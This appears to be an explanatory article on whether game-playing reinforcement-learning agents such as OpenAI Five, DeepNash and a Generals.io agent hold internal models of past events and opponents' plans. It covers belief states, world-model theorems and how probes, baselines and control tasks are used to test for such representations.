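# Do game-playing AI agents internally represent past events and their opponents' plans?

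## What counts as an internal model in a game-playing agent?

A game-playing agent is a computer program that observes a game and chooses moves in it. Since 2019, neural networks that learn by playing have beaten the best human players at the video game Dota 2, the board game Stratego and the online strategy game Generals.io. An internal model is information about the game that the network holds internally and uses to choose its moves. Strong play alone does not establish that an agent has one, because quite different mechanisms can produce the same moves. This is true even when it is natural to say that the agent remembered where the enemy base was, guessed that its opponent was saving up for an attack, or saw the attack coming.

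### Policies, training and hidden information

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it has observed into its next action. OpenAI Five, the system that defeated the Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, uses a neural network with about 159 million adjustable numbers as its policy. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) defines the policy as a function from the history of observations to a probability for each possible action. The program draws one action at random according to those probabilities. As the network computes, each of its units takes on a numerical value, called an activation. The agent's internal state consists of the activations at a given moment and any memory carried over from earlier steps. Researchers look for a model in this internal state.

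Reinforcement learning sets the network's adjustable numbers. The agent plays and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. The reward can be very sparse. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026), the agent received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing in between, and it went on to rank first in ten consecutive weekly standings of the game's public one-against-one ladder. OpenAI Five's designers added smaller rewards for things like collecting resources. Neither scheme rewards the agent for remembering anything or for correctly guessing what its opponent intends. If the trained network holds such information, either the information helped it win or it is a by-product of something else that did.

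Game-playing agents usually train through self-play, against current or earlier copies of themselves. OpenAI Five played its latest version in 80 per cent of training games and older versions in the rest. In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) instead trained a population of 30 agents together on Capture the Flag, a video game in which two teams try to steal each other's flags. Each agent's teammates and opponents came from that population. Either way, the agent meets a limited range of opponents, so when it seems to infer another player's plans, it may only have learned responses that suit the way its training partners behaved.

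Hidden information is anything about a game that a player cannot observe, such as an opponent's cards, position or plan. Games vary greatly in how much they contain. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, report 1,326 possible hands in Texas hold'em poker and more than 10³³ possible piece configurations in Stratego, where each side conceals the types of its 40 pieces. In Generals.io, a "fog of war" hides every cell of the map except a player's own cells and their immediate neighbours, although a public scoreboard shows both players' total land and total army. In chess and Go, players can see the whole board but not the opponent's plan.

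### How the past reaches the agent

An agent can act on an earlier event only if some trace of that event is available to its current computation. One way to keep such a trace is recurrent memory, in which the network passes a set of numbers from each step to the next and overwrites them as it goes. Training alone determines what such a memory keeps. OpenAI Five uses a 4,096-unit LSTM (long short-term memory) layer for this, and the Capture the Flag agent has both a recurrent network and an external memory that it can write to and read from.

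Another approach is to give the network the whole history as input. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent World Beliefs*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, on over two million simulated poker hands in text form. Because the record of the hand is in its input, the network doesn't need to carry an early bet forward from step to step and only has to pick out the relevant parts.

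Designers can also write the past into the current observation with program code. DeepNash, a Stratego agent that reached human expert level in 2022, chooses each move from a single observation. That observation encodes the last 40 moves and the types that each piece can still have given the history of the game (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022, *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*). The Generals.io agent receives the location of the enemy base once it has spotted it, plus a 512-step record of the opponent's land and army totals. Many systems combine methods. OpenAI Five has an LSTM, but its inputs also include the time since it last saw each hero (the main characters that players control) and every unit's health over the last 16 steps.

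How information about the past reaches a network strongly affects what finding it there would mean. If a researcher found the position of a long-unseen enemy base in the internal state of the Generals.io agent, this would show only that the network had preserved information already in its input. The same finding in an agent with only recurrent memory would show that the network had learned to retain the information.

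### Memory, inference and anticipation

Three claims about such agents tend to run together, and Generals.io supplies an example of each.

*The agent stores a past event.* Suppose a scouting unit sees the enemy base on turn 60 and dies, and fog covers the base again. On turn 200 the agent sends its army to that cell, although nothing in its input since the sighting has indicated where the base is. The claim is that the agent's internal state held the base's position in the meantime. The game's log shows where the base actually was.

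*The agent infers an opponent's plan.* A constant land total and a growing army total suggest that an opponent is consolidating rather than expanding. Straka and colleagues gave their network these running totals so that it could make this kind of inference. Saying that an agent infers a plan means that its internal state distinguishes one plan from another before the opponent has carried it out. This is harder to verify because game logs don't record intentions, so a researcher may need an opponent whose goal is known in advance, such as a scripted one.

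*The agent anticipates a threat.* A player can send an army through the fog to attack an undefended base from behind. The claim is that the agent's internal state represents the coming attack before the army is visible. Researchers can then check later turns to see whether the attack happened.

None of these implies the others. An agent can represent the position of the enemy base but have no information about what the enemy will do next. It can register danger because its own base is undefended, whatever the opponent intends. It can also classify an opponent as consolidating without computing where the opponent will attack.

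Information about the agent's own future is easy to mistake for foresight about the opponent. Jaderberg and colleagues looked for 200 yes-or-no features inside their agent, including "Did I see my teammate recently?" and "Will I be in the opponent's base soon?" The second concerns where the agent itself is heading. Berner and colleagues asked whether OpenAI Five plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. Answering that question would help explain the agent's own intentions, but it would not show whether the agent has information about its opponent's.

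### Explanations that need no model

The simplest alternative to an internal model as an explanation is a reactive policy, whose action depends only on the current observation. An agent that pulls its army home whenever an enemy unit appears within five cells of its base will seem to plan ahead to a spectator who missed the unit. Reactive policies can also play very well. DeepNash, which is reactive in this strict sense, won 42 of 50 ranked matches against expert human players, although the program code that builds its observation includes information about past events.

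A cue-to-action habit is a learned link between a recognisable pattern and a response, without information about what the pattern indicates. Unlike a reactive policy, it can respond to patterns that unfold over time. If an opponent's land total usually stalled before an attack during self-play, training will favour falling back whenever the total stalls, and the agent will seem to have read its opponent's plan. The habit can be distinguished from a representation of the plan only when the cue and the plan don't match, such as when an opponent stalls for some other reason or attacks while still expanding.

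The extreme case of a habit is a lookup table. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, point out that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly from a stored list of move sequences, and that it would be unhelpful to say such a program has a model of the game. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, similarly distinguishes memorising examples from having an internal model that tracks real regularities and supports reliable prediction, but treats the difference as a matter of degree. In practice, networks are likely to combine internal models with habits. Li and colleagues cite a network trained on the board game Othello that has an internal model of the board but still relies on a variety of brittle rules of thumb.

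The remaining rival explanation is that information found inside the network merely passed through from the input. Li and colleagues therefore count a world model as learned only if no equally simple function could compute the same facts directly from the input. This test is stricter than it sounds, because raw input often contains more information than one would expect. They give the example of a theorem by the mathematician Floris Takens. For a smoothly changing system whose state has *n* dimensions, 2*n* + 1 successive readings of a single quantity are generally enough to recover a smoothly distorted copy of the entire state. A human opponent is not a smooth deterministic system, so the theorem does not apply directly to Generals.io, but 512 steps of scoreboard totals may still contain a lot of information about events in the fog, even before the network processes the totals.

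### The belief state

In a game with hidden information, an ideal player would keep track of a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the hidden information given everything observed so far. Kamel and colleagues write it as *p*(*z* | *h*), where *z* is the hidden part of the game and *h* is the history of observations. A standard result for games of this kind is that the belief state is a sufficient statistic for decisions, meaning that a player who has it can forget the rest of the history and choose just as well.

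The rule for updating a belief is Bayes' rule, which Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, use in the form "posterior is proportional to likelihood times prior". Take an opponent who is one of two types, each equally likely at the start. On every turn type 1 plays move A with probability 0.8 and move B with probability 0.2. Type 2 plays A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The agent sees A, A, B. The likelihood of that sequence is

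- under type 1: 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128
- under type 2: 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.096

Since the prior probabilities are equal they cancel, and the probability of type 1 is 0.128 / (0.128 + 0.096) = 0.571.

The same calculation can be done as a running sum. Each move adds the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under type 1 to its probability under type 2. An A adds ln(0.8/0.4) = 0.693, and a B adds ln(0.2/0.6) = −1.099. The function 1 / (1 + e^−s) converts the total *s* back into a probability.

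| Observed so far | Running sum | Probability of type 1 |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0 | 0.500 |
| A | 0.693 | 0.667 |
| A, A | 1.386 | 0.800 |
| A, A, B | 0.288 | 0.571 |

Written this way, the belief requires only one number, which a recurrent network could raise after every A and lower after every B. That number would be the same after B, A, A, so an agent can have a perfect belief about its opponent's type without remembering the order of events. Information can also easily pass through from the input. If the designers had included the counts of A and B in the observation, the sum would be 0.693 times the count of A minus 1.099 times the count of B, and anyone could calculate the ideal belief from the input alone.

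If *p* is the probability that the opponent is type 1, the probability that its next move is A is 0.8*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*), or 0.4 + 0.4*p*, which is 0.629 after A, A, B. With only two types, the belief about the opponent and the forecast of its next move can each be calculated from the other. If B were an attack, measuring that one number could not show whether the agent was inferring the opponent's plan or anticipating the threat. Distinguishing the two requires a richer game, in which different plans can lead to the same next move.

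Engineers can build a belief state into an agent. Ataraxos, the Stratego system of Sokota and colleagues, has a separate belief network that models the opponent's hidden pieces. It learns from self-play games, where the true piece types are available. DeepNash has no such component. There is some evidence that a network that only learns to play can also form a belief without being designed to. Lambrechts (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, reports that as recurrent networks learned to estimate the value of actions, their internal states became more correlated with the correct belief about variables that mattered for acting well, and less correlated with the belief about variables that did not. This correlation does not show whether the network acts on the information.

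### Three conditions for a representation

Researchers disagree about how much a world model must contain. Ying and colleagues include the environment's dynamics, rules, objects and causal relations, so that an agent could use the model to simulate what would happen. Li and colleagues require only the current state of the world, in a form that a simple function can read. A workable definition for games lies between the two and covers internal information about the game's state or dynamics that the agent uses to choose actions.

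"Uses" is the demanding word in that definition. Machine-learning papers often call any intermediate activation a "representation", as Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, observes. Drawing on the philosophy of cognitive science, Harding sets out three stricter criteria, which translate readily to games:

1. The internal state carries the information.
2. The agent uses that information in playing.
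3. When the information is wrong, the agent errs in the matching way.

In the two-type example, the internal state carries the information if it differs systematically between games against type 1 and games against type 2. Researchers usually check this with a probe, a small model trained to predict a fact about the game from the agent's internal state, with the agent itself left unchanged. A successful probe does not show that the agent uses the information. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) stress in *Use and usability* that a state can contain relevant information in an easily readable format and still have no effect on anything the system does. Testing for use requires an intervention, in which researchers deliberately change the internal state and check whether the agent's behaviour changes as predicted.

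Matching errors should appear in the 16 games out of 100 in which a type 2 opponent opens with A, A. A well-calibrated agent then wrongly favors type 1, giving it a probability of 0.8. If it acts on that belief, it should make the moves that would be right against type 1, which is a more specific prediction than that it will play badly. Baker and colleagues make the underlying point with the example of a person wearing prism glasses that flip the image. The wearer reaches to the wrong side even though their visual system contains as much information about where things are as anyone else's, so the amount of information cannot explain the mistake.

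Philosophers do not all accept this last condition. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts all three of Harding's criteria, but *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops misrepresentation, on the grounds that neither representing nor misrepresenting something explains any behaviour by itself. Even if the condition is not part of the definition, it is a useful test, and games make it unusually easy to apply. Because the game log records what was true at every moment, a researcher can find moments when the agent's supposed belief was false and look at what it did. If its mistakes are unrelated to that belief, it was probably acting on something else.

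"Belief" here means information about a variable in a game. Philosophers usually ask for more. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) would call a language model's internal state belief-like only to the extent that it is accurate, coherent, uniform across subjects and used by the model, and even they set aside questions about reference and communicative intent. Finding the value 0.571 inside an agent, and showing that its moves depend on it, would establish how that agent deals with that opponent, but not whether it believes anything in the sense that people do.

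## Does playing well require an internal model?

If playing a game well required an internal model, winning would show that an agent has one. Attempts to prove that good performance requires a model go back at least to the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often summarise as "every good controller of a system must be a model of that system". The theorem is weaker than this summary suggests, because its definition of a model includes even a rule that assigns the same action to every state. Since 2025, several researchers have proved stronger results using a stricter definition. Most of these results concern agents that can pursue many goals, whereas most game-playing agents only learn to win.

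### The general-agents theorem

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that receives a goal as part of its input and acts to achieve it. They ask what the agent must have learned about its environment's transition probabilities. A transition probability, written *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), is the chance that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Anyone who knows all of these probabilities can simulate any course of play.

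The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that every state can be reached from every other. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state and doesn't choose actions at random. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a set of such sequences, any one of which satisfies the goal. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest sequence.

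The agent doesn't have to be perfect. For every goal of depth up to *n*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance. The number δ is a bound on the agent's regret, the share of achievable success that it gives up. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's choices then determine an estimate of every transition probability *P*, with an error of at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

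If *P* is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.068 at depth 101 and 0.022 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that fails often must therefore have learned accurate probabilities if it meets the bound on long enough goals. For rare transitions, however, the error can be large compared with *P*, so a competent agent may know almost nothing about them. An agent that only pursues goals it can reach with its next action needs no model, since its choices can be optimal without revealing how large the probabilities are.

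Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

### Reading a probability from an agent's choices

The proof works by offering the agent a series of bets. Suppose that an attack on a fort succeeds with probability 0.7, and that the agent can always come back and attack again. A researcher who doesn't know this number gives the agent an either-or goal: attack ten times and succeed at most *r* times, or attack ten times and succeed more than *r* times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the two. The number of successes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances:

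| *r* | At most *r* successes | More than *r* successes | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.150 | 0.850 | more than 5 |
| 6 | 0.350 | 0.650 | more than 6 |
| 7 | 0.617 | 0.383 | at most 7 |
| 8 | 0.851 | 0.149 | at most 8 |

With ten attempts, a perfect agent switches from "more" to "at most" when the researcher raises *r* to 7. This happens only if the probability of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the researcher can estimate the probability without the agent stating it. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at 70 and narrows the range to between 0.694 and 0.704.

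An imperfect agent makes the estimate less precise. If δ is 0.4, the agent may still choose "more than 7", because 0.383 is more than 60 per cent of 0.617. The wrong choice at 6 or at 8 would fall below that 60 per cent threshold, so the agent switches at either 7 or 8.

### Random choices and hidden states

Many game-playing agents, including OpenAI Five, sample their actions from a probability distribution. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such agents as long as δ is below one half. At one half the method fails, because an agent could meet the bound by tossing a coin for every bet, and a researcher could learn nothing from its choices. Below one half, the researcher looks for the point at which the agent becomes more likely to choose the other option.

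Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. The agent can choose between succeeding in all of *r* attempts and failing in all of *s* attempts, which means comparing *p*^*r* with (1 − *p*)^*s*. In the fort example, a perfect agent would choose three successes over one failure (0.343 against 0.3), but one failure over four successes (0.3 against 0.240). Those two choices alone show that *p* is between 0.682 and 0.725.

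The extension also covers agents that observe only part of the state, even if every state looks the same to them. This demands little of the agent, because the goals still refer to the true states and nothing penalises it for taking a long time. It can wander at random until it happens to reach the fort and attack, possibly without ever detecting that it has achieved the goal. Only its first choice, between the two bets, requires any knowledge. Cifuentes points out that the result fails if the goals refer to observations instead. In a game with fog of war, the theorem could show that an agent has learned how often a certain kind of attack succeeds, but not that it has any information about where the enemy is now.

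*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) addresses memory more directly, using bets about future observations. Take two games of Generals.io in which the agent sees the same foggy map on turn 200, but on turn 60 it saw the enemy base in the east in one game and in the west in the other. Suppose the bet "an army sent east will find the base" wins with probability 0.8 in the first game and 0.2 in the second. If the agent's memory is the same in both games, it must bet the same way in both and will win half its bets on average. It could have won 80 per cent, so its regret, the shortfall as a fraction of the best win rate, is 0.375. An agent with lower regret must have a memory that differs between the two games.

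This argument applies to memory of past events, but only when the event affects a bet the agent has to make. As Nayebi notes, no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep a distinction that its tasks never test.

### Agents with only one goal

The biggest difference between the agents in the general-agents theorem and actual game-playing agents is the number of goals they can be given. A Stratego agent that learns only to win has no input through which a researcher could give it another goal, such as attacking ten times and succeeding at most seven times. The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which is not true of many games. A captured chess piece never returns, so repeated trials are possible only if starting a new game counts as a transition.

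The fewer goals an agent must be able to achieve, the smaller the model it is guaranteed to have. Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, prove that agents competent at a limited set of tasks must have a partial model. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, consider an agent with only one goal. If the agent sees the full state and all possible transition probabilities are equally likely beforehand, learning which policy is optimal provides exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the environment, where *n* is now the number of states and *m* the number of actions.

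For an environment with 20 states and 5 actions, this comes to about 46 bits, while a complete description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. Listing the policy's action for each state takes exactly the same amount of information, so a lookup table of best moves contains all of it. Harwood and colleagues make no claim about the form the information takes inside an agent, and their result gives no reason to expect anything more model-like than such a table.

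Richens and colleagues say explicitly that, even for agents with many goals, their theorem shows only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. A huge list of the right action for every goal and history would satisfy their assumptions, and a researcher could extract accurate transition probabilities from it, even though it only stores answers.

They also argue that the model must be encoded in a network's activations, because the activations determine the policy. But the extraction method combines the agent's responses to many goals, and the network may compute only what its current goal requires. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the internal state at a given moment contains the whole model.

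### Can an opponent count as part of the environment?

All of these results concern a single agent in an environment with fixed probabilities, and their authors do not discuss opponents. It is a reasonable inference, though, that an opponent with a fixed policy can count as part of the environment. Suppose that in state *s* the opponent plays move *b* with probability σ(*b* | *s*), and that *T* gives the probability of each outcome once both players have moved. The agent then faces the transition probabilities

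*P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) = Σ_*b* σ(*b* | *s*) *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*, *b*)

If the opponent's moves also depend on its cards or memory, the state has to include these, so the agent can't see the whole state. If the opponent learns or adapts during play, the probabilities change and the theorems no longer apply. This happens throughout self-play training, although researchers can freeze the opponent afterwards for testing.

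Even with a fixed opponent, a perfect model of *P* might include very little about the opponent. Suppose the agent's fort has a 30 per cent chance of falling on the next turn. The opponent might attack 30 per cent of the time and always succeed, or attack 60 per cent of the time and succeed half the time. Both give the same *P*, so an agent could predict the chance of losing its fort perfectly without having any information about what its opponent intends.

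The answer can change when the agent meets several kinds of opponent. In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study agents that face one of several hidden versions of an environment, called domains. They prove that if good play leads to the same state in two domains but requires different actions there, any near-optimal agent's memory must differ between the two. The proof needs only one goal, so it can apply to agents that only learn to win. If each type of opponent counts as a domain (again an inference), a near-optimal agent's memory must differ between two types of opponent whenever those types call for different replies in the same position.

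Yamin and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a small maze called ForkWorld. A corridor leads to a fork, and the agent has to reach the end of either the upper or the lower arm. In half the games the "up" and "down" controls are secretly swapped. An agent without memory reached the right end 19 per cent of the time, worse than guessing, because the conflicting training signals often left it dithering at the fork. Agents with some form of memory succeeded 75 to 88 per cent of the time.

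The researchers then trained probes to predict from each agent's internal state whether the controls were swapped. The probes did no better than chance on the first visit to the fork, when no agent could yet know. After the agents had tried an arm and returned, the probes were 97 to 100 per cent accurate for the agents with memory and 50 per cent accurate for the one without.

One of the successful agents had no recurrent memory and received its last few observations and actions as input. Its internal state could differ between the two versions of the maze because its input already did. The theorem requires only that memories differ, and a trace of one telltale move is enough to make them differ. An agent could therefore meet this requirement by learning to respond to a cue with a particular action, without representing its opponent's plan.

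### Why a stronger player might have a poorer model

There is also an argument that better play could lead to a worse model. Two models of a game are value-equivalent for an agent if they assign the same values to its available moves, and so lead to the same choices. An agent rewarded only for winning gains nothing from a model more accurate than the value-equivalent one that needs the least computation. In a version of Othello with a button that wins the game on the first turn, an agent could play optimally by pressing the button, without knowing anything else about Othello. A real example is a chess endgame table, which lists a perfect move for every position with only a few pieces left but contains no concepts such as a pin or a fork.

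The argument is sound as a claim about what optimal play requires. It agrees with the theorem of Yamin and colleagues, under which an agent can treat two domains alike if the same actions are good in both. An Othello network trained on skilled games also appeared to represent the board less accurately than one trained on random legal games, although neither network had learned by playing to win.

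In a long game, however, an agent can safely discard few facts. Take the two types of opponent from the previous section, where the sign of a running sum shows which type is more likely. Suppose the agent has one good reply to type 1 and another to type 2, so only the sign matters for its next move. The sum is positive both after A, A (1.386) and after A, A, B (0.288), so the best reply is the same. If the opponent now plays B, the sums become 0.288 and −0.811, and the best replies differ. An agent that had kept only the sign would choose the wrong reply in one of the two cases.

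Storage is another constraint. A table of best moves can be stored for chess positions with only a few pieces, but not for a game as large as Stratego. A network has to compute good moves in positions that never came up in training, and working out some facts about the position may be the most efficient way to do that. This makes an internal model more plausible in large games but doesn't prove there is one, since a collection of rules of thumb could also be compact.

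### What recurrent networks keep and discard

Lambrechts found that recurrent networks gained information about relevant variables during training and lost information about irrelevant ones. Lambrechts also estimated the mutual information between the networks' internal states and the correct belief state, that is, how many bits of information each provides about the other. In the T-Maze task, a signal at the start indicates whether a treasure lies up or down at the far end of a long corridor. With a corridor of length 50, no network with less than 5 bits of mutual information achieved the best possible score.

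The networks had to remember only the signal, which is one bit, but the best ones retained about 6.5 of the 6.67 bits needed to specify where both the treasure and the agent are in the maze. Lambrechts notes that estimating the value of actions, as these networks learned to do, generally requires more information than choosing the best one. What an agent retains can therefore depend on how it was trained as well as on what good play requires.

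To test whether an agent retains irrelevant information, Lambrechts gave it noisy observations of up to four quantities that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward. As the value-equivalence argument would predict, training reduced the information about these quantities in the agent's internal state, but didn't eliminate it. With four such quantities, the internal state still contained more information about them than about the relevant variables, because the irrelevant quantities varied so much. The network also kept gaining relevant information and losing irrelevant information long after it had learned to act optimally, so an agent can play perfectly while still holding information that further training would remove.

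These tasks had no opponents, but they show that perfect play and the presence of information don't always go together, so researchers can't reliably infer either one from the other. Finding a fact inside a strong agent doesn't show that the agent needs it, and researchers have to examine the agent's internals to learn whether a particular fact is there.

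## What does it show when a probe can read hidden facts from an agent?

If a probe trained on an agent's activations can predict a fact about new games, the activations contain information about that fact. But that doesn't mean the agent worked anything out. The fact may already have been in its input, or the probe may have derived it from simpler facts.

### How to build a probe

Indian Rummy, a card game with hidden hands, provides a complete example. Each of two players holds 13 cards from a 52-card deck. On each turn a player takes either the face-up card on top of the discard pile or an unknown card from the closed deck, then discards one card face up. The aim is to arrange all 13 cards into runs and sets. Mohan (2026), in *IRumAI*, trained a neural network to play this game and then tested whether its internal state contained information about the opponent's hand:

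1. The agent played 6,000 games against three hand-written programs. At every decision, Mohan saved the 256 activations of the network's last shared layer, along with the opponent's true hand from the game software.
2. Mohan used 80 per cent of the games to train the probe and held back the rest for scoring. All positions from the same game stayed together.
3. For each of the 52 cards, the probe computes a weighted sum of the 256 activations and adds a constant. Training adjusts these 13,364 numbers so that cards in the opponent's hand receive high scores.
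4. Mohan then compared the probe's scores with the true hands in the held-back games.

This probe is linear because it only adds up weighted activations. A nonlinear probe has at least one further layer between the activations and the answer, so it can compute more complicated functions.

Splitting the data by whole games matters because a player's hand changes by at most one card per turn. If turn 8 of a game were in the training data and turn 9 in the test data, a probe could score well by recognising the game and repeating the hand it had learned. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), which probed a chess network trained by self-play, removed exact duplicates and then split its data by position, so near-identical positions from one game could still appear in both the training and test data.

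### How to score it

The most obvious score, the share of correct answers, can be misleading. The opponent holds 13 of the 52 cards, so a probe that always answered "not held" would be right 75 per cent of the time. The problem is worse for rare facts. If an attack is coming in 2 per cent of positions, a probe that never predicts one is right 98 per cent of the time.

Mohan reports two scores that avoid this. The AUC ("area under the curve") is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen card from the opponent's hand higher than a randomly chosen card from elsewhere, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Top-13 recall is the share of the opponent's hand that is among the 13 cards the probe scores highest. Guessing gives 25 per cent.

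A probe with a high AUC can still raise mostly false alarms when the event it predicts is rare. Suppose a probe raises an alarm before 90 per cent of attacks and in 10 per cent of all other positions, which gives an AUC of 0.9. In 1,000 positions, 20 of which precede an attack, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 98 false ones, so only 16 per cent of its alarms are correct. Researchers therefore also need to report this percentage, called precision, for rare events.

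Another solution is to balance the data. For yes-or-no facts, the AlphaZero study used equal numbers of positive and negative examples, so that guessing would be right half the time. For quantities, it used *r*², the share of the variation that a probe predicts. A probe that always answered with the average would have an *r*² of 0, and a worse probe would have a negative *r*².

### Was the fact already in the input?

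A raw-input baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the agent's observations instead of its activations. If it does as well as the probe on the activations, the network may just have passed the fact along. For example, the AlphaZero study found that a linear probe could read the number of pieces each side has in chess from every layer at every stage of training, but also directly from the input, so the result doesn't show anything about what the network learned.

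*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested whether an agent's activations contained its future route in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto targets. For each square, a probe with only 160 adjustable numbers predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. The answer for most squares was "never", so the study used a score that gives rare answers as much weight as common ones. The probes on the activations scored far higher than the baseline probes on the observations.

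Some of that advantage may arise because the activations for one square can combine information from many squares, whereas a baseline for one square uses only that square. Widening the input to a 3 × 3 patch improved the baselines considerably but barely helped the probes on the activations. A baseline that uses the whole board is a stricter test.

For agents with recurrent memory, a probe that beats a baseline given only the current observation shows that the agent has retained something from earlier. To show that the agent has also transformed what it retained, the probe must beat a baseline given the entire history. The result can differ from one fact to another even within one game. In simple matrix games, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that a linear baseline on the raw input came close to the probe on a language model's activations when predicting the opponent's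 mix of moves, but stayed at chance when predicting the opponent's type.

### Did training put it there?

Beating a linear raw-input baseline doesn't show that the network learned anything, because even random processing can make facts easier to read. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a Rummy opponent has picked up exactly one of two cards, the 7 and the 8 of hearts. Let *a* be 1 if the opponent picked up the 7 and 0 otherwise, and define *b* in the same way for the 8. No weighted sum of *a* and *b* gives the answer, since either pickup alone would have to raise the sum while both together would have to bring it back down. But if one unit in the network computes max(0, *a* + *b*) and another computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1), the answer is

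max(0, *a* + *b*) − 2 max(0, *a* + *b* − 1)

A linear probe can use the two units to compute whether the opponent has picked up exactly one of the cards. A large layer with random weights will often contain units that allow a similar computation, so researchers run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. If the probe does equally well on that copy, training did not produce the result.

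AlphaZero's network turns 7,616 input numbers into 16,384 activations per layer, so even random processing could make facts easier for a probe to read. The AlphaZero study addressed this by probing the network at many points during training. One probe predicted the overall evaluation of a position by Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine. Random processing can't explain how much this probe improved during training. It did very badly early on and began to improve substantially after 16,000 training steps. From 64,000 steps on, it reached an *r*² above 0.75 after ten layers.

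### Did the probe do the work?

A flexible enough probe can learn the answers itself. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in probes that predict a word's part of speech from a language model's activations. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random but fixed label, so that "cat" might always count as a preposition, and trained the same probes to predict these labels. A probe can do well on this control task only by memorising which label goes with which word.

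| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling, so its 97.3 per cent accuracy is weak evidence about the activations. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the difference between a probe's accuracy on the real labels and its accuracy on random ones. Shrinking the probe to 10 hidden units made it much more selective and barely reduced its accuracy. Dropout, the most popular way of limiting such probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

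Selectivity also depends on the model being probed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran control tasks on an untrained language model and found that accuracy on the random labels dropped substantially. The probes had been relying on the trained model's activations even to memorise random labels.

Unlike words, most positions in a long game never recur, so a probe trained on random labels for positions could memorise little that would help it in new games. A more likely problem is that the probe only reads how far the game has gone. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the real labels. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them among states at the same position in a sequence, and *Refit the Probe* (2026) moves each sequence's complete series of labels to another sequence. In Rummy, a researcher could pair the agent's activations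 on turn 8 of one game with the opponent's hand on turn 8 of another. Any score above guessing would then come from something turn 8 has in common across games, such as which cards players tend to keep.

### Should probes be simple?

These controls favour small probes, but not everyone agrees that smaller is better. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can find. Their argument starts from the data-processing inequality, a theorem according to which processing can lose information but never add any. For an agent, it reads

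*I*(fact; internal state) ≤ *I*(fact; everything observed so far)

where *I* is mutual information. A probe's accuracy gives a lower estimate of the left-hand side, and a better probe gives a closer estimate. On this view there is no difference between reading a fact from the activations and learning to compute it from them, since both require the information to be there.

Pimentel and colleagues themselves point out an awkward consequence of the theorem. If a network's activations are different for every sentence, they contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentences do. The same is true of games. A full record of a Rummy game contains everything a player could infer about the opponent's hand, so a network that merely copied the record would have as much information about that hand as one that had made every possible inference.

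The two networks differ in how easy the information is to extract. The AlphaZero study gives the example of an encrypted image, which contains the same information as the original but is of little use to a viewer. It suggests thinking of a network's layers as making information available to an observer with limited computing power. Pimentel and colleagues object that "ease of extraction" needs a proper definition.

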